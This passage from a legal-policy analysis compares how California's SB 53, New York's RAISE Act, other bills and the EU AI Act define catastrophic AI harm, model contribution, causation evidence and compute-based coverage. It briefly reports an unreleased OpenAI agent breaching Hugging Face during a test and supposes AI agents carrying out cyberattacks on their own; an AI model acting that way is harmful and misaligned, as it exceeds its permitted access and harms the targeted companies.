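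There is a case for reading the final text more broadly. SB 53's findings list AI-enabled hacking among the catastrophic risks that arise from "malicious uses and malfunctions", and people direct most malicious uses. The act also requires courts to construe it liberally to achieve its purposes. Oddly, the narrow reading makes an attack less likely to count the more closely a criminal supervises it. A judge could avoid this result by interpreting "oversight" as supervision by someone trying to keep the model safe, which would exclude an attacker.

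The word "intervention" weakens that argument because it covers any person's involvement, good or bad. A court also can't easily use liberal construction to restore a word that the legislature removed. The broad reading is more plausible when the attacker delegates most of the work. Someone who gives an AI agent a list of 200 companies, tells it to break into as many as possible and returns two days later has chosen the targets but has hardly supervised the attack. Much would depend on how a court interpreted "meaningful", which the statute does not define.

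SB 53's definition probably excludes a model that only helps a human hacker, but it may include a model that carries out an attack itself after brief instructions from a person. As models take over more of the work of hacking, a growing share of attacks will be of the second kind. A developer can assess both risks in its framework, but the law would be a weak basis for penalizing a developer that ignored the risk of its model helping human hackers.

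The first RAISE Act and SB 3444 have no separate provision for cyberattacks. They count conduct by a model that would be a crime if a person committed it, including "aiding and abetting" a crime. Aiding a crime requires someone else to commit it, which suggests that a model's help to a human hacker might count. The model must still act with no meaningful human intervention. A chatbot answers without an employee approving each reply, but the hacker types the questions, and either fact could determine whether this condition is met. Under SB 3444, the developer would argue for the broad reading, because the bill's liability shield would then cover more attacks.

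Accounts of Anthropic's draft leave it unclear which approach it takes. Tom's Hardware describes the cyber route as "AI-powered or -enabled cyberattacks", which would include attacks that a person directs. Baker Botts refers only to a cyberattack but says the draft uses language from California's SB 53. If the cyber route uses that language, the same gap would limit when the government could stop a release. In both accounts, the weapons route covers only biological weapons. If so, the suspension power would not cover a model that could help someone make a nerve agent, although SB 53 treats chemical and biological weapons alike.

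SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act exclude risks from lawful activity of the federal government. If the US military used a model in a lawful cyber operation that destroyed $2 billion of an enemy's equipment, the developer would not have to count the risk of that damage. The exclusion does not cover foreign governments, state governments, or unlawful acts by federal officials. SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a contract between a developer and a federal agency. The remaining exclusions, for publicly accessible information and for harm to which the model did not materially contribute, concern the model's role in the harm rather than the harm itself.

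### Four past attacks

Four attacks in which AI played no known part give an idea of how large these figures are. The question is whether the attacks would have been large enough to count if a model had contributed to them.

In March 1995, members of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released sarin, a nerve agent, on five Tokyo subway trains. Fourteen people eventually died. About 5,500 went to hospitals, though many were frightened rather than poisoned. *Ataxia* (Smithson and Levy, 2000), a study of chemical and biological terrorism, reported that hospitals classed 17 patients as critical, 37 as severe and 984 as moderately ill, mostly with vision problems. The critical and severe cases total 54, or at most 68 with all of the dead added. The attack would therefore have narrowly met SB 53's 50-person threshold, but only because serious injuries count as well as deaths. It would have missed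 the 100-person threshold in the first RAISE Act and SB 3444 unless a court counted some of the moderate cases as serious injuries.

The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people in the United States and sickened 17 others, too few to meet any of the numerical definitions. It is less clear whether the attacks would meet the monetary test. Schmitt and Zacchia (2012), in *Total Decontamination Cost of the Anthrax Letter Attacks*, estimated that cleaning the contaminated buildings cost about $320 million. The FBI has put the total damage above $1 billion. The cost of cleaning a building is a reasonable measure of the damage to it, but the larger figure probably includes expenses that aren't property damage.

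The sender also posted the letters in two batches, about three weeks apart. Under SB 53, a court would have to decide whether the two batches were a single incident, whereas the word "scheme" in the July draft would clearly have covered both. SB 1047's threshold would have been harder to meet, even with the higher estimate, because its weapons provision required mass casualties and did not accept financial damage as an alternative. Only its clause on other harms of comparable severity might have applied.

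NotPetya is the clearest case. In June 2017 Russian military hackers hid destructive malware in an update to Ukrainian accounting software, and it spread to companies around the world, including the shipping firm Maersk and the drug maker Merck. A White House assessment, which the former homeland security adviser Tom Bossert confirmed to *Wired* in 2018, put the damage at more than $10 billion. Part of this was lost business, but the malware also made data and software on a huge number of computers unusable. If only about a tenth of the total was property damage, that damage alone exceeded $1 billion. The attack would almost certainly have met the money test in every text in the table. It was also probably a single incident, since it spread from one update.

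The attack's size alone would not have made it a catastrophe under SB 53. If the hackers had used a model only to write the malware and had released it themselves, the law's cyber route would probably not have covered the attack, even though it was one of the most expensive on record. The attack would have qualified if a model had run the campaign and chosen its own targets.

The 2025 cyberattack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover, which stopped its production for about five weeks, shows how much the definition of property can matter. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British nonprofit that grades cyber incidents, estimated the cost to the UK economy at £1.9 billion, or about $2.5 billion, most of it from lost output at the company and its suppliers. The company's accounts recorded £196 million in direct costs for the quarter. The damage was more than twice what SB 53 requires if lost output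 counts, but probably well below the threshold if only repair and recovery count. A careful drafter would state whether losses from interrupted business are included.

### Comparing deaths with dollars

A harm needs to meet only one of the casualty and money tests, so it matters whether the two are about equally demanding. US agencies compare deaths with money using an official figure, the value of a statistical life, which they derive from what people will pay, or accept in wages, for small changes in their risk of death. The Department of Transportation's figure is $13.7 million in 2024 prices.

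At that value, $1 billion is equivalent to about 73 deaths. SB 53's 51 deaths come to about $700 million, and the 101 deaths in its July draft come to about $1.4 billion. Halving the death threshold therefore changed the casualty test from harder to meet than the money test to easier. SB 1047's $500 million is equivalent to about 36 deaths.

Injuries make a bigger difference. The department values a "serious" injury, the third of its six grades, at 10.5% of a life, or about $1.4 million, so 51 of them come to roughly $73 million. A "critical" injury, two grades higher, is valued at 59.3% of a life, and 51 of those come to about $414 million. By the department's method, an attack can meet SB 53's casualty test with less than a tenth of the harm that the money test requires.

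The casualty figure may not be too low, despite this comparison. The official value measures small risks spread over many people, and a legislature may reasonably care more about 51 people hurt in one attack than about 51 separate accidents. It may also think that destroyed property, which an owner can insure and replace, should reach a much higher total before the state treats it as a catastrophe. The comparison is more useful for answering the opposite complaint, that $1 billion is so high that the law would rarely apply. If an attack hurts people, the money test will rarely decide whether the law covers it.

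Inflation will also slowly make the money test easier to meet, while the casualty test stays the same. SB 1047 would have raised its dollar figure with inflation every year, but SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act fix theirs at $1 billion. With inflation at 3% a year, $1 billion in ten years would buy what about $744 million buys now. Starting in 2027, California's Department of Technology must review SB 53's definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer every year, but nobody has to review its definition of catastrophic risk. New York's amended act is a little more flexible, because the office that administers it must publish a yearly report from 2028 and can recommend changes to any part of the law.

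## Showing that the model contributed

Even an attack that kills hundreds of people falls outside these definitions unless an AI model contributed enough to it. SB 1047, the first RAISE Act and SB 3444 cover harm that a model "caused or materially enabled". SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act apply when a developer's activity will "materially contribute" to the harm, and for weapons they also require the model to give "expert-level assistance". The table compares these tests. The SB 53 wording comes from the California Legislature's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) and the amended RAISE wording from the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026).

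| | SB 1047 | First RAISE Act | SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | SB 3444 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Link between model and harm | "Caused or materially enabled" | "Caused or materially enabled" | "Materially contribute" | "Caused or materially enabled" |
| Minimum quality of help with a weapon | None | None | Expert-level | None |
| Leaves out public information | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Extra conditions if a person inflicts the harm | No | Yes | No | No |

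None of the texts defines "materially". Suppose a trained chemist makes a poison in four months with a model's help and would have needed six months alone. The model contributed to the attack, but it is harder to say that it enabled something the chemist could already do, so "contribute" is probably an easier test to meet than "enable".

The term "expert-level" makes SB 53 stricter still, because the weapons route requires both a contribution from the model and help of that quality. A novice may most need patient correction of basic mistakes, which any competent technician could give, and a court might not call that expert-level. An expert-level answer to a specialist who already knew it would contribute nothing.

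SB 53 applies its test mostly to events that haven't happened. The developer judges whether there is a "foreseeable and material risk" that its model will contribute to a catastrophe, so nobody has to prove what caused a particular death. After a disaster, the question is whether the model did contribute, but the developer still answers it first, when it decides whether it must report the harm to the state.

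To use SB 3444's liability shield, a developer would have to argue that its model materially enabled the attack. It would probably have argued first that the model played no part, and lawyers may make both arguments in the alternative.

A bill in the Minnesota Legislature also uses "caused or materially enabled", but for harm to 25 people or $1 million in damage. Many ordinary frauds are that large, so the contribution test would decide far more cases there than in California.

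### Information that is already public

SB 53 does not count the risk from information in a model's answer if the public can already find that information in "a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model. For example, a developer doesn't have to assess the risk that its chatbot will repeat an encyclopedia article about nerve agents. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed this exemption among the bill's concessions to opponents.

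The scope of the exclusion depends largely on the word "form". It probably covers a model that recites public information, but not one that tutors the user. The facts someone needs may be scattered across dozens of papers that disagree with each other. A model that collects them, settles the disagreements and explains what the user did wrong last time has produced something that was not public in that form. A developer could reply that every individual fact was public, but if that were enough, the legislature would have had no reason to mention form.

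SB 1047 had a similar exclusion, but it applied only to information that "an ordinary person" could reasonably get, so a fact published only in a specialist journal might not have qualified as public. It also ruled out only "covered" models as public sources, meaning roughly those that cost more than $100 million to train. A frontier developer could therefore have called dangerous instructions publicly accessible if a small, free model already gave them. Under SB 53, developers can't make that argument because no foundation model of any size counts as a public source.

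The first RAISE Act and SB 3444 have no such exclusion. In SB 3444, the omission again favors the developer, because the shield could cover an attack that relied on instructions anyone could have looked up.

### Ordinary lawsuits

Victims who sue for compensation must also satisfy the general law of negligence. *SB 1047 (Wiener)*, the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the earlier bill, cites the state's basic rule, section 1714 of the Civil Code.

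The claimant normally has to show that the harm would not have happened without the defendant's carelessness. California juries ask whether the carelessness was a "substantial factor" in causing the harm, meaning more than a remote or trivial one. Under the standard jury instruction, conduct is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have occurred without it.

A developer can argue that if its model had refused, the attacker would have used a competitor's. If that is true, it may defeat the claim, and if every developer can make the same argument about the others, the victims of a careless industry recover nothing. SB 53 avoids this problem because its definition does not count other chatbots as public sources, but that rule does not bind a jury in a negligence case. The claimant would need evidence that the competitors' models would have refused too, or would have given worse help.

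A separate difficulty is that courts sometimes hold that an attacker's deliberate crime breaks the chain of responsibility. After the Oklahoma City bombing, victims sued the company they said had made the fertilizer in the bomb. In *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives* (1998), a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of their case. It reasoned partly that the company had no reason to expect the crime, because such a bomb was so complicated that few people could have built one. A developer would find this argument hard to use if its own tests showed that its model increases the number of people who could build such a bomb.

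A federal judge in New York reached the opposite result in 2003, in the litigation over the September 11 attacks, and refused to dismiss claims that the airlines had screened passengers carelessly and that Boeing had designed weak cockpit doors. Airport screening exists to stop hijackers, and a crime doesn't usually excuse a defendant whose job was to guard against it. AI developers look more like the airlines than like the fertilizer company, at least once they have published a framework that describes how they prevent such attacks. But the law is unsettled, and Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey (2024) concluded in the RAND report *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages* that states might take markedly different approaches to misuse by third parties.

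The first version of the RAISE Act addressed the model's contribution in its definition of harm. Under the New York State Senate text, harm inflicted by "an intervening human actor" counted only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in it, if the developer could reasonably have prevented or mitigated it, and if the person's conduct was "reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence" of those activities. The word "probable" might have defeated most weapons cases, because when hundreds of millions of people use a model, a mass poisoning by one of them is foreseeable but not probable. New York dropped the clause when it adopted California's wording, after the governor had reportedly threatened to replace the bill or veto it (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*).

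Several families have sued AI developers over a relative's death. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother blamed a chatbot for her 14-year-old son's suicide. A federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed in May 2025, but the companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided what caused the death. In December 2025, the estate of Suzanne Adams, whose son killed her and then himself, sued OpenAI and Microsoft, alleging that ChatGPT had reinforced his delusions about her. This suit is a closer parallel to misuse because Adams never used the product, and the model could have contributed to her death only through another person's violent act.

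### A trial with novices

A claimant would also want to show how much models help people in general. Written tests suggest that they help a great deal. According to METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. But these tests don't measure whether a model can help someone succeed at laboratory work.

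Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this with a randomized trial of 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. One group of 77 could use the internet and leading AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the other 76 people could use only the internet. The participants worked without human guidance for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Their five tasks modeled parts of making a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a virus common in gene therapy and not known to cause disease. The people who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

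The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), against five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Chance could easily account for this difference. More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), but that difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also got further through the procedures, with higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

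Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues afterward fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both a modest reduction in success and a large increase. For completing the core tasks, the estimate was 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

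The participants' experience with the AI models may explain the small effect. The models often gave wrong genetic sequences and reagents for the cloning task, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. People who used AI more did no better at growing cells than people who used it less.

The trial does not prove that AI gives no meaningful help. Its designers had expected success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. The actual rates were much lower, so the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2, which at such low rates means close to a doubling of the success rate. The trial also used models from mid-2025. Developers have released far more capable ones since, and no comparable laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models seems to have appeared. On the other hand, the researchers had the models' safety classifiers (filters that block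 dangerous requests) switched off, so an ordinary customer might have received less help.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect in computer-based tasks. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat experts on three of the four task sets that had an expert comparison. The two results are compatible if the hard part of laboratory work is physical skill and judgment, which written answers convey poorly. A cyberattack is carried out entirely on a computer, so the gap between knowing how to do it and being able to may be smaller, but neither study tested that.

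### From relative risk to probability of causation

Courts already use group statistics to draw conclusions about individual cases in toxic-tort suits, where someone with a disease sues the maker of a chemical or drug and nobody can tell from the disease itself what caused it. They start with the relative risk, which is the rate of the disease among exposed people divided by the rate among unexposed people.

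Applied to AI, the method works as follows. Imagine two equally large groups of people attempting a task, one with AI and one without, and a relative risk of 1.4. If 100 people succeed without AI, 140 succeed with it. About 100 of those 140 would have succeeded anyway, and the other 40 owe their success to the model. For any one of the 140, the chance that the model made the difference is 40 ÷ 140, or about 29%. In general:

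probability of causation = 1 − 1 ÷ relative risk

A civil claimant must usually show that causation is more likely than not (a probability above 50%), which means a relative risk above 2. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1995), a federal appeals court applying California law required the families of children with birth defects to show that a morning-sickness drug had more than doubled the risk.

| Figure from the laboratory trial | Relative risk | Probability of causation |
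|---|---|---|
| Result for the core tasks | 0.79 | None shown |
| Modeled estimate for the core tasks | 1.32 | 24% |
| Modeled estimate for a typical task | 1.4 | 29% |
| Top of the interval for a typical task | 2.62 | 62% |

A claimant relying on this trial alone would lose on the best estimates. The top of the interval would be enough to win, but a claimant can't simply choose that value.

Forecasters had expected a larger effect than the trial found. Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. Hong and colleagues report that respondents predicted 12% success without AI and 27% with it. That is a relative risk of 2.25 and a probability of causation of 56%, which is above the 50% threshold, so a court that relied on expert opinion instead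 of the trial might have reached the opposite verdict.

The formula also assumes that no one who would have succeeded alone fails because of AI. Suppose that 20 of the 100 people who would have succeeded alone had failed because of the model's wrong answers, while 60 others had succeeded because of its right ones. The total would still be 140 and the relative risk 1.4, but 60 of the 140 successes, or 43%, would depend on the model. Since the models in the trial did give wrong answers, 29% may be too low even for the tasks the trial studied.

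### Why a per-task figure does not describe an attack

An attack requires success at several tasks, and AI's effects on them can multiply. If AI multiplied the chance of success by 1.4 at each of three independent stages, the combined relative risk would be about 2.7 (1.4 × 1.4 × 1.4), which gives a probability of causation of 64%. But the stages are not independent, since a careful person tends to do well at all of them. The trial's estimate for the three core tasks together was only 1.32. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, where AI might help more or hardly at all.

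The trial also could not measure whether AI leads more people to try, because the researchers paid everyone to take part. If a model made attempts 1.5 times as common and success 1.4 times as likely, successful attacks would be 2.1 times as common, just over the legal threshold. Attackers may also differ from the participants. The same model might help a trained biologist more than a novice, because the biologist can recognize a wrong answer and ask a better question, or it might help the biologist less if they already know most of what is needed.

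A "material contribution" test may not require a doubled risk. In *Rutherford v. Owens-Illinois* (1997), the California Supreme Court held that a cancer victim could prove causation by showing that exposure to a company's asbestos product had been a substantial factor in the risk of cancer, without proving which company's fibers had started the tumor. A substantial factor only has to be more than "negligible or theoretical". If courts read SB 53's "materially contribute" in the same way, a model that removed one of several real obstacles could count even if the attacker might have managed without it. But the court designed the rule for asbestos victims, who often can't trace a particular fiber to a particular company, and a judge might see no need for it where there is a record of the attacker's conversations with the model.

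### What developers have admitted and who holds the logs

Developers' documents help a claimant with foreseeability more than with causation. Developers publish system cards, which report a new model's tests and safeguards. In the February 2026 card for GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI treated the model as "High" in biological capability. OpenAI's framework uses that level for models that could give people with basic technical training meaningfully more help in creating known biological or chemical threats than the tools available in 2021. The same month, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 under its AI Safety Level 3 standard, which it designed for models that might significantly help people with a similar background make such weapons.

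OpenAI's 2021 baseline predates ChatGPT, so the comparison is with a world without chatbots, as it roughly is under SB 53's public-information exclusion. Both companies assign these levels partly as a precaution, and neither card is proof that a model has helped anyone make a weapon. But after an attack, a developer that had published such a card could hardly say the misuse was unforeseeable.

Chat logs are the best evidence of causation because they concern the actual attacker rather than an average novice. Logs showing that an attacker was stuck for a month, received a correction from the model and succeeded the next day would be far more persuasive than a relative risk of 1.4. Logs might also show that the model refused to help or that the attacker ignored its advice.

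When a model runs on a company's servers, the company holds these logs and any internal warnings about the account. Adam Raine's parents, who sued OpenAI over his suicide, found his conversations on his phone, but strangers injured by an attacker have no such access. Adams's estate says OpenAI declined to hand over the full history of her son's chats. Courts can order companies to produce logs, and in May 2025 a judge in a copyright case ordered OpenAI to keep conversations it would otherwise have deleted. But a victim has to know that the attacker used AI before asking for such an order.

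SB 1047 would have helped claimants here. The bill would have required developers to take reasonable care that critical harms could be "accurately and reliably attributed" to the models that caused them, and to keep detailed test results for as long as a model was available plus five years. SB 53 has no attribution duty, and it exempts incident reports from California's public records law, so victims could not get a developer's report through a public records request. If an attacker ran an open-weight model on a home computer, the developer would have no logs to produce, and the only copy of the conversation might have been on a machine the attacker destroyed.

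## Choosing which developers are covered

A developer needs to know whether a law covers it long before a victim's lawyer could use an attacker's chat logs to argue about what the model contributed. Some duties start at or before release, so the developer must plan for them before training the model, when nobody knows whether it could help someone kill 50 people.

OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 shows that the company accurately forecast the finished model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from small models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. The company added that some specific abilities remained hard to forecast, and skill at troubleshooting a virus culture is that kind of ability.

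A law that covered only models able to cause a catastrophe would also be circular, because a developer would have to test its model to learn whether the law required testing. A developer that skipped the tests could claim it had no reason to think it was covered. Legislators therefore usually use training compute to decide which developers are covered, and the harm definition to specify which dangers those developers must look for.

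### Estimating training compute

For most current language models, a simple formula gives a good estimate:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to make its prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust that parameter.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from July 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

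6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

That is nearly four times the 10^25 operations at which the EU's AI Act presumes a model is especially capable, but only 38% of the 10^26 threshold in the American state laws.

GLM-5, which the Chinese company Z.ai released with open weights in February 2026, needs more care. Z.ai gives it 744 billion parameters and 28.5 trillion training tokens, but the model uses only about 40 billion of those parameters for any one token. The formula needs the smaller number:

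6 × 40 billion × 28.5 trillion ≈ 6.8 × 10^24

GLM-5 is below both thresholds. Using all 744 billion of its parameters in the formula would give 1.3 × 10^26 and wrongly place it above both.

The formula covers only the main training run. In AGORA's copy of SB 53, the count also includes compute used for later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward for good answers) and other material modifications. A developer that used 9 × 10^25 operations on the main run and 2 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning would cross the threshold during reinforcement learning, possibly without having planned to. A developer that has started training but not finished is also covered if it intends to use enough compute.

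Outsiders can check these sums only when a company publishes its figures, and the leading American companies mostly don't. Singer and Phillips-Robins relied on outside analysts' estimates when they wrote in October 2025 that only a few models, including some from OpenAI and xAI, exceeded 10^26.

### The scope tests

| Rule | Test for the model | Test for the company |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | More than 10^26 operations, costing over $100 million | None |
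| SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | More than 10^26 operations | Over $500 million in annual revenue, for the fuller duties only |
| EU AI Act | Presumption above 10^25 operations; the European Commission can designate others | None |
| AI Kill Switch Act (federal bill) | Compute costing over $100 million | At least $500 million in annual revenue from the technology |
| Anthropic's framework | More than 10^25 operations | Over $500 million in annual AI revenue, or over $1 billion a year on AI research and development |
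| RAISE Act 2.0 (New York bill) | Not the basis of the added coverage | Over $1 billion spent on its models in three years |

A model can meet SB 1047's computing condition without meeting its cost condition. Suppose a processor can perform 10^15 operations a second and achieves 40% of that in training, which is typical. It completes about 1.4 × 10^18 operations an hour, so 10^26 operations take about 69 million processor-hours. At a rental price of $2 an hour, the run costs $139 million and SB 1047 would have covered the model. At $1.40 an hour, the same run costs $97 million and the bill would not have covered it.

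Under California's bill, developers would have estimated their own training costs, using average cloud prices at the start of training. Inside Global Tech explained that a state agency could have changed the compute threshold from 2027, but not the $100 million cost threshold, which would only have risen with inflation. So even if the agency had lowered the compute threshold to cover new cheap, capable models, the bill would still have excluded any that cost less than $100 million to train.

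New York's first version of the RAISE Act had the same two conditions. MultiState reports that the amended act replaced them with California's approach, in which compute alone makes a company a frontier developer and revenue determines whether it is a large one. The amended act also exempts academic research at accredited colleges and covers only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026) says the location of a company's headquarters doesn't determine whether the act covers it, and advises developers to document their compute assumptions and their affiliates' revenue.

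SB 53 counts affiliates' revenue too, so a small laboratory owned by a large company can't avoid the fuller duties by earning little itself, though an independent startup can. Safe Superintelligence, which the former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, raised billions of dollars while planning to sell nothing until it had built a superintelligent system. If such a company trained a model with 10^26 operations, SB 53 would treat it as a frontier developer with only the lighter duties. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would go further by adding a revenue threshold to the basic category of frontier developer, which has none in California.

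Anthropic (2026) can cover a startup with little revenue because it accepts high research spending instead. The framework's compute threshold is a tenth of California's, so it would have covered Meta when Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, whereas that model alone would not have brought Meta under SB 53. The framework's criteria are compute and money, although it describes covered models as those with "strong enough capabilities to pose catastrophic risks". It leaves a threshold based on capability for later.

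The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, sets its coverage threshold in dollars rather than operations. It covers systems "developed utilizing" computing power that would cost more than $100 million at cloud prices determined by the Secretary of Homeland Security. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes this as the cost of training, but "developed" is arguably wider and might include failed runs and experiments. The bill also uses $100 million as one of its harm thresholds, for economic damage that a system causes by unintended conduct.

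The bill's company test is narrower than California's. The $500 million must come from the covered technology, and the company must offer that technology to others through a hosted service or similar means. The bill would not cover a developer that used a powerful model only internally. Lieu and Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent had breached the AI platform Hugging Face. But that breach, as Broadband Breakfast points out, involved a model OpenAI had not released and began inside a test. The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November 2026.

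RAISE Act 2.0 would extend New York's law to any developer that had spent more than $1 billion on its models over three years, according to the news outlet PYMNTS. That averages $333 million a year, a third of the amount in Anthropic's test. A total of past spending is easy to calculate but slow to pick up new developers. A company that spent $900 million on its first model in its first year would not yet meet the threshold.

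### The European presumption

The EU's AI Act singles out general-purpose models with "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and uses training compute as evidence of them. It presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations qualifies. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting that condition, or of learning that it will, and can argue that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk.

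A model below the threshold may still qualify. The Commission can designate such a model on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent scientists. The criteria, listed in an annex to the Act, are the number of parameters, the size and quality of the training data, the compute, the kinds of input and output, results on tests of capability and autonomy, the number of registered end users, and the model's reach in the EU market. The Act presumes that reach is high once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model.

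The Commission could in principle designate GLM-5 despite its training compute of 6.8 × 10^24 operations. SB 53 gives no California official a similar power. The European approach creates uncertainty for developers, who can calculate their compute but can't predict how the Commission will weigh seven criteria.

### Why use compute at all

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) makes the fullest case for using training compute to decide which developers are covered. More compute generally produces a more capable model, which can generally do more damage. A developer can also estimate compute before training starts, measure it cheaply and let an outsider verify it. Very large training runs are expensive, so a high threshold exempts nearly all companies and researchers.

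Heim and Koessler recommend using compute as an initial filter to pick out models for closer examination, though they don't claim that it measures danger. They think the examination should decide what precautions a developer takes. A filter can be fairly crude and still be useful. If it sends ten models for testing and eight turn out to be harmless, the developers of those eight have lost some time and money. Missing a dangerous model is more serious, because that model is then never tested.

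The computer scientist Sara Hooker wrote *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) while leading research at the AI company Cohere. She argued that the relation between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, because better data, fine-tuning and access to tools can all make a model more capable without much extra training. She gave the example of Llama 3 8B, from 2024, which outperformed the much larger Falcon 180B, from 2023.

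A small model trained on enough data can use more compute than a large one, so comparing the models' sizes doesn't prove her point, but their compute, calculated with the formula, supports it. Llama 3 8B, the better model, has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which comes to 7.2 × 10^23 operations. That is about a fifth of the 3.8 × 10^24 operations for Falcon, which has 180 billion parameters and was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens.

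Hooker's evidence is a stronger argument against a fixed compute threshold than against using compute at all. Within a generation, models that used far more compute still tend to be better, and she suggested adjusting thresholds as the field changes and combining them with other measures of risk. But the state laws use a fixed threshold, so her criticism applies to them.

### Small and specialized models

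Governor Newsom warned in his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024) that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might prove equally or more dangerous.

This is most plausible in biology. Evo 2, which the Arc Institute and its partners released in 2025, was trained on DNA sequences instead of ordinary text. Its largest version has 40 billion parameters and was trained on about 9.3 trillion tokens, each a single DNA letter. The training took 2.2 × 10^24 operations, or about 2% of the state threshold. The developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals and plants because of the risk of misuse, though no compute threshold in the table would have required them to.

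President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It set a lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Evo 2 exceeds that lower threshold twentyfold. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

SB 53 has no such second figure. It also covers only foundation models, so a purely biological model would probably be too specialized to fall under the law, however much compute it used. Newsom signed SB 53 a year after the veto, although its 10^26 threshold excludes the same small models he had objected to leaving out of the vetoed bill. His objection was a sound reason to add a biological threshold, or a power like the Commission's, but a weaker reason to leave large models unregulated, as he more or less accepted by signing SB 53.

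### Distillation and computation during use

A developer can also make a small model capable by distillation, which means training it on a larger model's output. In January 2025 DeepSeek fine-tuned several small models from other companies on about 800,000 examples, most generated by its R1 model. One of these models, with 32 billion parameters, beat OpenAI's o1-mini, then a recent commercial model, on several tests of mathematics and programming.

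The first version of the RAISE Act would have covered some of these models. According to A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety And Education Act* (2026), it applied to a model distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million in compute. MultiState notes that the amended act dropped this rule. Even the old rule applied only if the teacher was a frontier model, which R1 was not. DeepSeek had built R1 on a model with 37 billion active parameters, trained on 14.8 trillion tokens using about 3.3 × 10^24 operations.

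SB 53 doesn't mention distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Suppose a company trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and then uses its answers to train a small model with 10^24. The law counts compute for modifications to "a preceding foundation model", but the small model is new, so the large model's compute probably doesn't count toward it. The company remains a frontier developer because of the large model, but it would not have to publish a transparency report for the small one. A rival that trained a small model on answers collected through ordinary customer accounts might not be covered at all.

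The EU comes closer to closing this gap. Under the AI Act's recitals, which explain how to read it, the computation used to generate synthetic training data counts toward a model's total. It's less clear whether the computation used to train the teacher model also counts, and in this example that is by far the largest part.

Computation during use raises a different problem, because it can improve a model's results without adding to its training compute. Many recent models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and a user can get better results by paying for more of it. In December 2024 the ARC Prize Foundation reported that an early version of OpenAI's o3 had scored 75.7% on a set of visual puzzles, and that the same model had scored 87.5% when it used about 172 times as much computation.

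Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter, so GLM-5 needs roughly 8 × 10^10 operations per token. An attacker who generated a billion tokens with it would use 8 × 10^19 operations, about a hundred-thousandth of what Z.ai used to train it. A threshold based only on training doesn't count this computation. Including it wouldn't work well either, because the developer can't know before release how much computation customers will buy. It would be more practical to require developers to test a model with as much computation as a determined attacker could afford.

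### How fast the threshold drifts

Researchers keep finding ways to reach the same performance with less compute. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that the compute needed had halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of five to 14 months. Halving every eight months reduces the compute needed by a factor of 2.8 a year, and halving every five months reduces it by a factor of 5.3.

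If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today will take 10^26 ÷ g^t operations after t years. The table uses a threefold gain, close to the central estimate, and a sixfold gain, slightly beyond the fast end of the interval.

| Years from now | Threefold yearly gain | Sixfold yearly gain |
|---|---|---|
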